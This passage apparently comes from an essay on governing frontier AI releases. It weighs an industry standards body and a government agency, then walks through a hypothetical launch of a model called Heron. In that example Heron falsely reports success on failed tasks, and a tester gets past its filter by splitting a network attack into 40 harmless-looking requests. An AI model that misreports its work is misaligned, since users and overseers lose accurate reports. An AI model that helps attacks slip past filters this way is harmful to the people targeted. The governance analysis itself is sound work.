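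Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. The companies based the plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, but nobody has said how the new body would enforce its standards.

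Most American brokerage firms must join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA's rules and can review its penalties. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Without compulsory membership or a regulator above it, the Authority would lack much of what gives FINRA its power.

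According to a Chinese-language account by 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the organisers hadn't decided whether the Authority would run tests itself. They didn't expect the first assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models. Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI foundation's board, though the organisers hadn't yet approached everyone on their list. Both know the subject well, but METR might one day need the Authority's certification, and the OpenAI foundation controls one of the companies the Authority would judge.

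The Authority could therefore repeat the weakness of company-paid signers on a larger scale, especially if its members fund it and choose its leaders. It would be more useful for writing common tests than for deciding on launches. A reviewer would be in a stronger position citing a limit that three competitors had agreed on than one their employer had written alone. The limit might be lenient, though, if all three had to accept it.

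### A government agency

Only a government agency can bind a company that doesn't want to take part. Its reviewers don't depend on the applicant for their pay, but they can come under pressure from the White House, as the NRC's recent history shows. An agency would also need enough experts. According to 李, some of the people planning the Authority doubt that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has the resources for the job.

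A sensible arrangement would divide the work according to what each body does best. A company officer would sign off on launches, and an independent board committee would protect the officer and hear appeals. Outside assessors would check the evidence, using tests that an industry body might help write. A government agency could block the few models capable of causing a catastrophe. Companies could start on everything except the agency's veto without a new law.

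### A launch with two missed criteria

Suppose a company wants to release a model called Heron on 1 June. In February it set five criteria, and Heron meets three of them. It misses the other two:

- Testers give Heron 1,000 office tasks in which one step is bound to fail. It may falsely report success in no more than 10, but does so in 24.
- Ten hired experts spend two weeks trying to use Heron to break into a copy of a hospital's network. None may succeed, but one does on the ninth day.

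On 1 May the test team sends the full results to the release officer, the board's safety committee, an outside assessor and the chief executive at the same time. The product team can't edit the results first. The company's servers block customer access to Heron unless the officer or, on appeal, the committee has approved it.

The committee chose the assessor and controls her fee. She picks 200 of the office tasks without telling the company which ones, runs them again and finds five false reports, or 2.5 percent. Bad luck is also a poor explanation for the original result, because if Heron's true rate were 1 percent, Heron would make 24 or more false reports in 1,000 tasks only about once in 9,000 tries.

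The officer refuses on 12 May. She describes both failures in her notice and explains what would change her decision. The committee and the chief executive can each refuse a release even if she approves it, but the chief executive can't sign in her place. The assessor has no veto but can write to the committee without going through management.

The successful expert had split his attack into 40 harmless-looking requests, and Heron's filter had checked each one separately. Engineers change the filter to check all of a user's recent requests together. Because this alters the system, the company repeats all five tests, with ten new experts for the hospital network. None of them succeeds. Ten failed attempts can't rule out a success rate of one in four, so the officer also requires monitoring of suspicious accounts before she accepts the result.

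Heron still makes 22 false reports in the office tasks. The launch date has passed, and the chief executive asks the committee to override the officer. He wants to sell Heron only to software developers, whose automatic checks would expose most false claims of success. The company's rules allow an override on this criterion but never on the hospital network, where a mistake could kill people. Only directors who own no shares and don't sit on the company's main board may vote. They approve the limited release by two votes to one and complete this record:

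| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Missed criterion | No more than 10 false reports in 1,000 tasks; Heron made 22 |
| Officer's decision | Refused, because some customers will switch off their automatic checks |
| Assessor's finding | In a trial on software tasks, the checks caught 18 of 22 false reports |
| Directors' decision | Two named directors in favour, one against |
| Reasons | With the checks on, about 4 false reports in 1,000 should get through |
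| Conditions | Software development only; automatic checks stay on; no release of the weights |
| Expiry | 90 days, or sooner if the company retrains Heron or gives it new tools |

The committee sends the record to the officer, the assessor and the test team that day, and to CAISI five working days before the launch. CAISI can object but can't block the release unless Congress gives it that power. Customers find the missed criterion and the conditions on the first page of Heron's safety document. The public version leaves out only the details of the hospital attack.

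In the sixth week, customers report 31 false claims of success, mostly at firms that had switched off the checks. The officer can withdraw a model without anyone's approval, so she takes Heron offline that afternoon and moves its customers back to the previous model. She sends her reasons to everyone who received the override record.
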